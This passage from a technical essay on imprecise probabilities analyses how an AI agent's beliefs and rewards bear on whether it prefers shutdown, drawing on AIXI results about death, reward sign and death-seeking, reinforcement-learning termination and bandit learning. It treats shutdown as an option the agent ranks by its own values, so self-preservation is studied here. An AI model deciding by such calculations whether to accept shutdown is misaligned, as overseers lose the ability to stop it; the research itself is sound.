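A span can also stay wide when the evidence clearly bears on the question. In 2010, the philosopher James Joyce gave the example of a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Joyce's agent includes in its set every way of spreading belief over the possible biases, so its span for heads runs from 0 to 1. It then sees 1,000 tosses, of which 500 land heads. Every function that responds to evidence moves toward 0.5, but for any number between 0 and 1, the set contains a function so little affected by the tosses that it gives that number even after them, so the span still runs from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

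A family of functions that Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, calls "learning priors" makes the stubbornness measurable. Each has a starting probability γ and a weight λ, and after s heads in n tosses it gives the next toss a probability of

(λγ + s) / (λ + n).

The example of the 40 handovers used this rule with λ at 10. With the same λ, and γ running from 0 to 1, the 1,000 tosses narrow the span to between 0.495 and 0.505. But a function with λ at one million and γ at 0.9 still gives heads a probability of about 0.9 after those tosses. If the set has no upper limit on λ, its span never narrows.

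Joyce accepts this result, on the grounds that someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no definite view of how the tosses should change their opinion. Joyce also mentions that people with less strict standards could avoid the result by requiring every function to start between two limits, such as 0.3 and 0.8, and to give some probability to every range of biases.

Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that these requirements are not enough. For every value between the limits and every finite run of tosses, some function meets both requirements and ends up at that value. For example, a function that starts at 0.799 with a weight of about 32,000 falls to 0.79 after the 1,000 tosses.

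A learning prior behaves as if the agent had already seen some imaginary tosses, and Vallinder also suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails. But this limits only the starting probability, so by Vallinder's own theorem it can't be enough. A million imaginary tosses with four heads to every tail would meet a limit of four to one and still outweigh the real tosses. The agent needs a limit on the number of imaginary tosses, which is λ.

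### Is the problem global?

Vallinder argues that if an agent's set must include every function compatible with the evidence, as Joyce's strict standard requires, inertia would spread to almost all of the agent's beliefs. An agent with no evidence would have to start with nearly every function, because principles such as "match your beliefs to known chances" constrain beliefs only after the agent learns a chance. Its span would therefore run from 0 to 1 for every proposition that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false.

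The agent would also be unable to narrow those spans. It could infer from a coin's symmetry that the chance of heads is one half only if it knew that the time of day, for instance, makes no difference, and its span for any physical theory that implies this also runs from 0 to 1. It could defer to an expert only if it already had grounds for thinking that the person is one. Vallinder concludes that the span for any proposition would stay at its widest unless the evidence logically entailed the proposition or its negation.

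Such an agent could not learn from 40 handovers or any other number. This seems a decisive reason to reject the strict standard, and Vallinder uses it as one. It does not count against imprecise beliefs in general, because an agent may start with a smaller set. But that set would go beyond the agent's evidence, and Joyce criticized precise beliefs for doing the same.

### Replies, and what they imply when there is no evidence

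The statistician Peter Walley had already accepted in 1991 that complete ignorance rules out learning, but replied that slightly less than complete ignorance is enough for learning to occur. An agent's probabilities for the first toss can span 0 to 1 and the agent can still learn quickly, as long as every function in its set has a modest λ. Bradley similarly argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs, and supports the learning priors by requiring that the order of the tosses make no difference, a symmetry called *exchangeability*. Rationality may not fix λ, which Bradley describes as arguably a matter of taste.

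Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes to solve belief inertia by placing requirements on the set of credence functions as a whole instead of on each function separately. For example, such a requirement could permit any one function that barely changes with the evidence but forbid a set that still spans 0 to 1 after a thousand tosses.

Others add structure to the set. Vallinder considers weighting each function by how well it predicts the data. The span for the coin would stay wide, but most of the weight would move to functions that assign a probability near 0.5. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, go further and give the agent sets of beliefs about its sets of beliefs. A simpler option is to discard any function that gave the data too low a probability. Vallinder objects that the result can then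 depend on the order in which the evidence arrives, and that the agent may end up with no functions.

These proposals help with the coin because each toss is evidence about the next. They help much less with an outcome that is independent of everything the agent observes. In the formula for learning priors, n is the number of observed cases of the same kind. If n is zero, each function stays at γ, whatever its λ. Exchangeability would help only if the agent could treat what follows its own shutdown as one more case in a series it has watched. A requirement that the set respond to relevant evidence has no effect, because the agent gets no such evidence.

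Weighting the functions does not help either, because Lim shows that Bayes' rule leaves the weights unchanged when every function gives the data the same probability. Discarding functions that predicted V badly also leaves the span for U unchanged if the set contains every pairing of a belief about V with a belief about U, since each belief about U is then still paired with a belief about V that predicted well. If some pairings are missing, discarding functions could narrow the span, but only if the functions with extreme beliefs about U happened to be the ones that predicted V badly.

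Hibshman and Weninger's model could settle the matter in another way. They conjecture, with support from simulations, that the highest-level beliefs in their model converge on an even spread over the original set, and they propose this spread as a natural starting point. An agent that adopted it could average over its set to get a single number. That number would depend on the measure of distance between probability functions, not on anything the agent had observed about U. Hibshman and Weninger chose their measure because it seemed the most intuitive.

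### Signals of uncertain quality

In other cases an agent gets relevant data forever and uses them sensibly, but its beliefs remain somewhat imprecise. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, imagine a series of urns with five balls each. Each urn contains one "coin ball", and a single coin toss at the start determines whether the coin balls are all black or all white. A different administrator for each urn picks the other four balls and must include at least one of each color. The agent sees one draw from each urn.

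Between one and three of the administrator's balls are black, so the probability of a black draw is between 0.4 and 0.8 if the coin ball is black, and between 0.2 and 0.6 if it is white. At the start, the coin ball is equally likely to be either color, so the probability that the first draw is black ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Epstein and Schneider prove that if 60 percent of a very long series of draws are black, the agent becomes practically certain that the coin ball is black. Its range for the next draw is then 0.4 to 0.8, which is higher than at the start but just as wide, because the next administrator is a stranger and earlier draws are no evidence of what a stranger will do.

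The proof requires a step beyond Bayes' rule. Sixty percent black draws could also come from a white coin ball and a long series of administrators who each chose three black balls. Under Bayes' rule alone, the agent would have to take this explanation as seriously as any other. Epstein and Schneider therefore let it discard explanations that fit the data much worse than the best one. Early draws can also make the agent less precise about the coin ball. If it discards no explanations, a single black draw changes its probability that the coin ball is black from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.57 to 0.67.

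When the agent draws repeatedly from one unchanging urn, all the imprecision eventually disappears. Whether this happens elsewhere depends on whether the agent views its cases as products of one stable process. Epstein and Schneider apply the idea to stock returns, where an investor can learn the stable part of the average return but not the part that varies for poorly understood reasons. The handovers could be similar. If 70 percent of a long series went well, but the chances in any particular handover might be up to 0.1 higher or lower, the agent's span for its own case would settle at 0.6 to 0.8 and it would prefer shutdown. If the chances might be up to 0.2 higher or lower, the span would settle at 0.5 to 0.9 and the gap would remain.

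### Consequences the agent cannot list

So far we have assumed that the agent can at least list what might happen. *Awareness of Unawareness Begets Indecisiveness* models people who know that their actions may have consequences they can't foresee. These people can't compare some bets because they can't assess how those consequences would affect their welfare.

Suppose shutdown has a 90 percent chance of a familiar result worth 0.6 and a 10 percent chance of something the agent can't imagine, which might be worth anything from −1 to 2. Shutdown is then worth between 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44 and 0.54 + 0.2 = 0.74, so the agent can't rank it against a sure 0.55. This gap in its preferences exists even though all the probabilities are precise. The gap comes from ignorance, though formally it looks like one based on taste, and finding out what the unknown consequence is could close it. An agent that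 has shut down can't find out. The gap would also close if staying on carried the same chance of the same unknown consequence and was otherwise worth a known amount, because the unknown part would then cancel out.

An agent can be aware of the unknown without having gaps in its preferences. *Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) gives axioms under which an agent has a definite probability of discovering unknown consequences and assigns them a utility, even though it can't imagine them and they may not exist. If the agent values the unknown consequence at 0.5, shutdown is worth 0.59 and the agent prefers it. If it uses 0 instead, it stays on. It is hard to see what would justify choosing 0.5 over 0, since the agent can't say what it is valuing.

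### Starting with one precise prior

Many Bayesians would reject premise 3, because they think a rational agent should start with a single probability function, its *prior*. Their best-known argument comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who showed that an agent whose betting prices violate the laws of probability can end up with a set of bets that is sure to lose money.

As Bradley sets it out, this argument assumes that the agent will always take one side of a bet. An agent with a span of 0.3 to 0.8 could pay up to 0.3 for a bet that returns 1 if the work succeeds, sell that bet for 0.8 or more, and decline to trade at prices in between, so nobody could lock it into a sure loss this way. But the agent can't decline to choose between staying on and shutting down, so it must act as if it had some view. *Should you go with your best guess?* replies that the number someone gives when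 forced to pick one need not be what they actually believe. A person who names 0.5 under pressure may still have no better reason for 0.5 than for 0.6.

An agent with a precise prior also needs some way to choose it. One proposal is to treat possibilities equally when there is no reason to favor any of them, but the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides the possibilities. Bradley discusses a well-known puzzle about a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 meters. If one spreads belief evenly over the length of a side, the probability that the next box has sides of at most 1 meter is 1/2. If one spreads it evenly over the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square meters, the probability is 1/4. The agent faces the same problem. If it divides the possibilities into "the work goes well" and "the work goes badly", it gives success a probability of 1/2 and stays on.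 If it divides them into "well and on time", "well but late" and "badly", it gives success a probability of 2/3 and shuts down.

Bayesians usually reply that the choice of prior matters little because evidence will correct it. That reply works for the coin because, as Vallinder points out, any single learning prior eventually gets close to the coin's true bias, though this can take a very long time. It doesn't work for an outcome that is independent of everything the agent will see. A precise prior removes the gap, and an agent that has to act may reasonably adopt one, but its choice then rests on a number that no observation can correct. If one agent starts at 0.5 and another at 0.6, the first will stay on and the second will shut down, however much evidence about V they share.

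## What an agent can learn about its own shutdown

An agent considering shutdown may be unsure how likely it is to be shut down, how much value its objective assigns to being shut down, or what will happen in the world afterwards. Only uncertainty about what happens afterwards fits premise 1 of the argument for permanence, which is that the agent's ranking depends on outcomes it cannot witness. Some agents have objectives that don't depend on what happens after shutdown.

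### How likely shutdown is

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines what an idealized agent called AIXI would believe about its own death. At each step, AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, takes an action and receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it.

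Some programs get stuck and never produce the next percept, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI has to include them, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. If it gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible percept 0.3, then 0.1 is missing. Mathematicians call such a probability function a *semimeasure*. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies at that step, meaning that it is shut down and never restored. AIXI chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so if the next percept never comes, it never acts again.

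For any environment with a risk of death, we can construct a safe twin by scaling up the probabilities of the percepts at each step until they add up to one. The twin gives each percept at least as high a probability, so whenever the agent survives a step that carries a risk of death in the original, Bayes' rule shifts weight from the original to the twin. Martin and colleagues prove that the weight never shifts the other way.

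Suppose an agent gives a probability of 50 percent to the hypothesis that every step carries a 10 percent risk of death, and 50 percent to the hypothesis that no step carries any risk. The chance of surviving 20 risky steps is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. After surviving 20 steps, the agent's probability for the risky hypothesis is

(0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.11.

The agent's estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5 percent to about 1 percent. Only its death could have been evidence for the risky hypothesis, and a dead agent does not update. Martin and colleagues call this an "observation selection effect". They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk goes to zero along the path it actually takes, even if the true environment is risky.

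This updating is sound, though it may look like a mistake. Imagine 1,000 such agents, half of them in risky environments. After 20 steps, all 500 agents in safe environments are still running, along with about 61 of the others. An agent that is still running has a 61 in 561 chance, or about 11 percent, of being in a risky environment, which is what it believes. Those 61 agents are wrongly confident that they are safe, and their confidence grows for as long as they keep running.

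An agent's estimate of its shutdown risk can still rise under the theorem. The theorem pairs each risky environment with a twin that matches it in everything else the agent might see, but other evidence can favor one risky environment over a different, safer one. If a warning light is more common in environments where shutdown soon follows, seeing the light will raise the agent's estimate. Seeing similar agents shut down may also raise it.

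An agent with imprecise beliefs can also learn how dangerous its usual actions are by surviving them. If its probabilities for the risky hypothesis start between 0.1 and 0.9, they range from about 0.01 to 0.52 after 20 steps, and none is above 0.05 after 50 steps.

### Fatal actions the agent never takes

An agent's survival is evidence only about the risks it has taken. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. AIXI never jumps. If it initially assigned a 50 percent probability to the cliff being fatal, it still does after a million safe steps. For an agent that never jumps, a fatal cliff and a harmless one are observationally equivalent, like Worlds A and B for the hospital that never prescribes drug D. AIXI can therefore become sure that it will survive if it keeps acting as it has, without concluding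 that nothing could kill it.

A hospital that prescribes drug D learns whether patients recover. An agent that jumps off the cliff, however, can learn only that the cliff is harmless, because it would not survive a fatal jump to observe the result.

Imprecise beliefs about whether jumping off the cliff would be fatal can leave an agent unable to rank jumping against staying put. Suppose jumping is worth 1 if the agent survives and 0 if it dies, while staying put is worth 0.55. If the agent's probabilities for surviving the jump run from 0.1 to 0.9, it cannot rank the two options, and surviving while it stays put will not narrow that range, however long it stays. This gap comes from uncertainty about whether the jump would kill the agent, so it would exist even if the agent did not care what happened after its death.

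### What stopping is worth

AIXI values a course of action by multiplying each possible reward by its probability and adding up the results, with less weight on later rewards. A percept that never arrives adds nothing to this sum, so death counts as zero even though no one explicitly assigned it that value.

Martin and colleagues make this explicit by constructing an equivalent environment whose probabilities add up to one. They assign the missing probability to an extra "death percept", which has a reward of zero and repeats forever once it appears. They prove that every policy has the same value in both environments. The extra percept is a formal device and need not stand for death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise takes a probability function that sums to less than one and assigns the missing probability to a symbol outside the usual alphabet.

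The implicit zero makes the agent's attitude to death depend on the sign of its rewards. For an agent that knows its environment, Martin and colleagues prove that:

- if rewards are never negative, and some available action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death;
- if rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

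Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.55 at every step it stays on, and death is worth zero. The agent stays on. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying on brings −0.45 at every step, and the agent seeks death. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally does not change an agent's behavior, but here the value of death stays at zero. If the designers had included a death state in the model with an explicit reward of zero, they could have subtracted 1 from that reward too. Death would then bring −1 at every step, and the agent would still stay on.

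Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, because an agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

### Endings in ordinary reinforcement learning

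In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect reward, it is standard to treat the end of an episode, such as one run through a maze, as entry into a state that the agent never leaves and that always gives zero reward. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses this convention.

The chapter describes a robot that gets −1 for every step it spends in a maze, which encourages it to leave quickly. If we add 2 to every reward, each step in the maze brings +1 and the robot does best never to leave. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c / (1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. This leaves all comparisons between states unchanged. In the maze, as with AIXI, adding a constant can change what the agent prefers because the value of the ending stays at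 zero.

Programmers also distinguish real endings from arbitrary ones. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library that separates *termination*, where an episode ends because of the state the agent has reached, from *truncation*, where time runs out. The learning algorithm treats the remaining value as zero after termination, but after truncation it uses an estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn. For example, if a car race terminates at the finish line, it doesn't matter that the car is about to crash. But if the experimenters just stop the simulation there, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

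Whether an algorithm treats a time limit as a real ending can make a large difference. If an agent earns 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, running forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Treating the time limit as a real ending would value the last step at 1 instead of 100. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated hopping robot under each assumption. When the time limit was part of the task and the robot could tell how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall, which gained it some extra distance. When the algorithm estimated the value of continuing past the limit, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though no training episode lasted more than 200.

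An agent can learn the value of a continuation it did not see, because it has been in similar situations in the middle of other episodes. But this estimate covers only the reward the agent would receive if it kept running, not what other people would do after it stopped.

When stopping has a stipulated value of zero, the agent has nothing to learn about that value, because every probability function in its set of beliefs gives the same zero. The agent may still be unable to rank stopping against staying on if it can't tell whether staying on would bring gains or losses overall, but it could observe those rewards by staying on.

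### Reading the missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that when a program stops producing output, we can regard this as a failure to predict what comes next instead of a prediction that the agent will die. On this interpretation, the missing probability represents total ignorance about how the agent's history will continue.

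Formally, they replace the semimeasure ν with a set of beliefs, made up of every probability function that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. Suppose an action can have a good result worth 1 or a poor result worth 0.4, and ν gives the good result a probability of 0.5 and the poor result 0.3. The missing 0.2 could belong to either result, so the set includes probabilities from 0.5 to 0.7 for the good one.

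To value the action, Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, which extends the idea of expected value to probabilities that don't add up. For a utility function f that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upwards.

For each level b, we take the probability that ν assigns to getting at least b, and add up these probabilities over all levels. In the example, both results are worth at least 0.4, so the probability is 1 for every level up to 0.4. Between 0.4 and 1, only the good result reaches the level, and its probability is 0.5. The integral is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

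We get the same figure by giving all the missing probability to the poor result, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Wyeth and Hutter note that for semimeasures of this kind, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected value in the set, so an agent that uses the integral ranks its options by their worst case.

If the missing 0.2 is instead the probability of death, and death has a utility of 0, the action is worth only 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. The table compares the two readings with an alternative that has a certain value of 0.65, and shows the effect of subtracting 1 from the utility of every result except death.

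| | Missing 0.2 is death | Missing 0.2 is ignorance | Sure alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| All lower by 1 | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.35 |

Subtracting 1 makes an agent that treats the missing probability as death switch from the sure alternative to the action, because death now looks attractive. An agent that treats it as ignorance chooses the action both before and after the subtraction, because every expected value in its set falls by 1, and so does the worst case.

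### Where the two readings part

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings give the same values when rewards are never negative and a reward of zero is possible. In that case, the worst continuation of a history is an endless run of zero rewards, which has the same value as death.

The readings can differ if every reward is above zero. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, an agent chooses between two actions at each step, and its rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, so repeating it forever is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the history has a 1/2 probability of ending before the reward arrives. The first reward from action 2 contributes 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, and the second contributes 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8. The total over all steps is 2/3, which is less than 1, so an agent that treats the ending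 as death prefers action 1.

On the other reading, the history continues in some unknown way, and the worst possibility is a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter point out that action 2 is then worth more than 2/3. Its value is 4/3, so the agent prefers it. If the missing probability really is a chance of shutdown, the agent is taking a much bigger risk than it realizes.

Even on the death reading, the agent may have a belief-based gap here about how likely shutdown is, like the gap about the cliff. If the history ends with probability q each time, repeating action 2 is worth 2(1 − q) / (1 + q), which equals 1 when q is one third. An agent whose set contains values of q from 0.2 to 0.5 values action 2 at anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33, so it can't rank action 2 against action 1.

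Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Their doubt seems justified, because in AIXI the missing probability comes from programs that get stuck, which has no obvious connection with whether an operator is about to switch the agent off. But they also acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Another option is to scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one, as in the construction of the safe twin. In the example, the good result then has probability 0.625 and the poor one 0.375, so the action is worth 0.775.

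An agent that uses the Choquet integral has no preference gaps, because it ranks options by their worst case. Under the unanimity rule, the action's value ranges from 0.7 to 0.82 over the same set, so the agent has a preference gap between the action and a sure 0.75. But the agent's ignorance is about which percept comes next, and it will see that percept if it keeps running. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable and always supplies another percept, AIXI's missing probability almost certainly shrinks to zero along the path it takes. On Wyeth and Hutter's reading, this means the agent's ignorance about its next percept disappears.

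### What happens in the world afterwards

All these agents value only their own histories of actions and percepts. Two worlds that differ only in what happens after shutdown give the agent the same history, so it has to value them equally. Wyeth and Hutter's framework allows nonzero utilities for histories that end. For example, designers could assign 0.6 to a history that ends with a tidy handover. But the agent would get the 0.6 whether its successors completed the work or ruined it, so premise 1 is false for an agent of this kind.

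Premise 1 is true in the original shutdown example because the agent's objective covers the work itself, whoever does it. An agent that cares only about its own rewards could have the same beliefs about the others and no gap, because it would value shutdown at zero under every one of those beliefs.

Medical statisticians study this difference under the name *truncation by death*, which occurs when patients die before researchers can measure the outcome. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, discusses trials that measure quality of life after two years, and argues that the scores of patients who have died are undefined rather than missing. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, likewise distinguish missing data, which someone could have collected but didn't, from outcomes that death prevents from existing.

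Rubin illustrates the problem with an invented population, in which the figures are average quality-of-life scores.

| Share of patients | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | 600 | Dead |
| 20% | Dead | 800 |
| 20% | Dead | Dead |

Survivors who took the drug have an average score of 700, and survivors who didn't have an average of 750, so the drug seems to reduce quality of life. But these averages come from different groups of people. Only the patients in the first row have a score under both treatments, and the drug raises their score by 200. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) explains that an effect on the outcome exists only for these "always-survivors", and that researchers can't identify them without strong assumptions.

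Rubin's table therefore contains both kinds of hidden outcome. A dead patient's quality of life is undefined, so it doesn't make sense to have imprecise beliefs about it. The effect on the always-survivors is well defined, but it can't be observed in any patient because of the fundamental problem of causal inference. Without further assumptions, the trial data in this example show only that the effect lies between −200 and 200, so it makes sense to have imprecise beliefs about it.

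Researchers can assign the dead a score, much as AIXI's value formula in effect does for the agent. The statistician Edward Korn suggested using the lowest possible score. Rubin (2006), in *Rejoinder to Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, replied that this mixes up the effect of a treatment with judgments about how bad death is, on which patients may differ. If the four groups in the table were equal in size and the dead scored zero, the drug's average effect would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) / 4 = 0, even though the drug helps every group for which the effect is defined.

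Leaving death out of the score can be just as misleading. Kahan and colleagues mention covid-19 studies that count the days patients spend on a ventilator. Patients who die early may spend fewer days on one, so death can look like a good result, just as it does to an agent whose rewards are all negative. Researchers can avoid this by giving patients who die a poor score, or by counting the days patients are alive and off the ventilator.

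An agent has no reward after shutdown, just as a dead patient has no quality of life, so someone has to decide what number, if any, to use instead. If the agent's values allow any number from 0.3 to 0.8 for having stopped, it can't rank stopping against a sure 0.55. Its inability to rank them is taste-based, and no fact about the world would resolve it. However, there will be a fact about whether the others complete the agent's work, which they will see even though the agent won't, so the agent can sensibly have imprecise beliefs about it.

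An objective that covers the world after shutdown need not leave a gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent values an orderly handover, which is certain if it shuts down, at 0.5, and adds 0.2 if the others then succeed. If it puts the probability of success anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, shutdown is worth between 0.56 and 0.66, and the agent prefers it to a sure 0.55. Its beliefs about what will happen after shutdown are still as imprecise, but the imprecision no longer affects its choice.

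## When the agent's own choices stop the evidence

A hospital that has never prescribed a drug could find out what the drug does by prescribing it. But it may never do so, because its beliefs imply that trying the drug isn't worth the risk, and those beliefs don't change unless it tries the drug. An agent can get stuck like this even if its beliefs are precise and it makes no mistakes.

### How a careful learner settles on the worse option

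Economists study this in *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and sees only the payoff of the arm it picked. Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) treated a seller's choice of price as a bandit problem. Even a seller who plans optimally over an endless future may never learn which price is best.

*Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) gives a version with two prices. Nine customers in ten will buy at the low price. At the high price, either eight in ten will buy or nobody will, and the seller thinks these two cases equally likely. If each unit costs $1 to make and the prices are $2 and $3, the low price earns an average of 90 cents per customer. The high price earns an average of either $1.60 or nothing, so its expected profit is 80 cents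 per customer.

A seller who cares only about the current customer charges $2 forever and learns nothing, since sales at $2 are the same in both cases. A patient seller has a reason to experiment, because one sale at $3 would prove that the high price is better. Gittins and Wang (1992) describe the best policy in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*. The agent gives each arm an index, equal to its expected immediate payoff plus an upward adjustment for what the agent might learn by trying it, and always picks the arm with the highest index.

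The table shows the index of the high price for a seller who gives each customer 10 percent less weight than the one before (a discount factor of 0.9). The index of the low price is always $0.90.

| Refusals at $3 so far | Probability that $3 is the better price | Expected profit from the next customer at $3 | Index of $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | $0.80 | $1.43 |
| 1 | 1/6 | $0.27 | $0.99 |
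| 2 | 1/26 | $0.06 | $0.40 |

The seller therefore tries $3 on up to two customers and, if both refuse, charges $2 from then on. If $3 is the better price, there is a 4 percent chance that the first two customers both refuse and the seller never finds out. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller would try a third customer, which cuts the risk to 0.8 percent. An even more patient seller would lower the risk further but could not eliminate it.

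### Beliefs that the evidence confirms but does not test

A seller stuck at $2 is in a *self-confirming equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent makes the best choice given its beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything it observes while making that choice. Its beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if it chose differently. Nash equilibrium is stricter because it requires each choice to be the best response to what others actually do.

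Earlier versions of self-confirming equilibrium assumed that agents average over their uncertainty in the usual way. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) extended the concept to agents who are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike not knowing the odds.

In their main example, members of a large population of "choosers" repeatedly meet randomly drawn opponents. A chooser can take a fixed payoff, say 1.25, or play one of two games of matching pennies, in which both sides pick heads or tails. In the low-stakes game, the chooser gets 2 if the picks match and 1 if they don't. In the high-stakes game, the chooser gets 4 or 0. The opponent loses whatever the chooser gains. If people keep playing a game and see their own payoffs, each side must split evenly between heads and tails in the long run, since the other side would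 exploit any imbalance. The low-stakes game is then worth 1.5 on average and the high-stakes game 2.

A chooser who is neutral about ambiguity never takes the fixed payoff. Whatever it believes about opponents in the high-stakes game, it can pick the side it thinks more likely to match and expect at least 2. If it has been playing the low-stakes game, it knows that game is worth only 1.5, so it switches to the high-stakes game, which is the only choice it will stick with.

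A moderately averse chooser can get stuck in the low-stakes game. It knows that game is worth 1.5 but has no evidence about the other one. It may think that opponents there either all pick heads or all pick tails, with equal probability. Picking heads then has an expected payoff of either 4 or 0. Battigalli and colleagues value such prospects with a formula that gives extra weight to the bad cases. In one version, this prospect is worth

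−(1/α) × ln(½e^(−4α) + ½),

where α measures aversion to ambiguity. The value is close to 2 when α is close to zero, but only about 0.68 when α is 1. Once α is above 0.26, it is below 1.5 and the chooser stays where it is.

An extremely averse chooser may never play. If it has always taken the fixed payoff, it has no evidence about either game, and with α above 2.44 its beliefs can make both worth less than 1.25. A chooser that considers only the worst case also declines to play, because the games could pay as little as 1 and 0.

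| Aversion to ambiguity | Choices that can last |
|---|---|
| α below 0.26 | High stakes |
| α from 0.26 to 2.44 | High stakes, low stakes |
| α above 2.44, or worst case only | High stakes, low stakes, fixed payoff |

As an agent becomes more averse to ambiguity, more choices become stable and none stop being stable. The agent knows the average payoff of the action it keeps taking, so its attitude to ambiguity doesn't affect that action's value. Greater aversion can only lower the value of the actions it hasn't tested, so an agent that had no reason to switch before still has none. Battigalli and colleagues prove this for all games in which agents observe their own payoffs.

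The chooser could avoid this problem by tossing a coin to pick heads or tails in the high-stakes game, which guarantees an average of 2 whatever the opponents do. But it would have to commit to following the result. Once the coin has landed heads, the chooser again faces an expected payoff of 4 or 0 and may prefer not to play.

### Does aversion to ambiguity discourage experiments?

The 2015 model describes where behavior settles, but not how it gets there. The 2019 paper studies a single agent that plans ahead and may experiment. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the agent's choices and beliefs end up in a self-confirming equilibrium, provided its prior includes some hypothesis that fits everything it will observe.

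They also argue that aversion to ambiguity tends to discourage experiments. An agent that learns only from its own payoffs can learn only by taking actions with uncertain odds, which are the actions it dislikes, so it may settle early into what they call a "certainty trap".

In one of their examples, a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are yellow or green. The agent bets on black or yellow each round, and a win pays 1. It thinks the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be two thirds, one third or zero. Betting on black teaches it nothing. Betting on yellow has the same average payoff at first, but after a win, yellow's expected payoff rises to 5/9. An agent that is neutral about ambiguity will therefore try yellow if it cares at all about the future. An agent that is more averse to ambiguity must be more patient for a single trial of yellow to be worthwhile. Under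 the same type of formula as before, its discount factor must be above about 0.35 if α = 1 and about 0.75 if α = 5.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that when only one action has uncertain odds, an averse agent stops experimenting no later than a neutral agent with the same prior. They also prove that whenever the averse agent ends up with the truly best action, so does the neutral one. In these cases, aversion doesn't change which actions an agent can settle on permanently, but it can make the agent more likely to get stuck with a bad one.

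Aversion can help when several actions are uncertain. Suppose an agent can bet aggressively, bet cautiously or not bet, and it thinks good and bad conditions are equally likely.

| Action | Average payoff in good conditions | Average payoff in bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive bet | 9 | 1 |
| Cautious bet | 5 | 4 |
| No bet | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The cautious bet pays 5 or 4 depending only on the conditions, so it reveals them at once. The aggressive bet pays either 10 or 0, and even in good conditions it pays 0 a tenth of the time. An averse agent starts with the cautious bet, learns that conditions are good and switches to the aggressive one. A neutral agent that ignores the future starts with the aggressive bet. If it gets 0, its probability for good conditions falls to 0.1, and it stops betting permanently. Battigalli and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because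 in this example the most informative action is not the most ambiguous one.

An ambiguity-averse agent still values information, and will typically pay more than an ambiguity-neutral one for a report that removes its uncertainty. It avoids experiments because it has to take an action with unknown odds to get the information.

### How inertia keeps a preference gap open

The agents above can rank all their options, so they have no preference gaps. An agent that follows the unanimity rule may have one. If it also keeps to the status quo whenever it has a gap, as Bewley's inertia assumption requires, doing so can keep the gap from closing.

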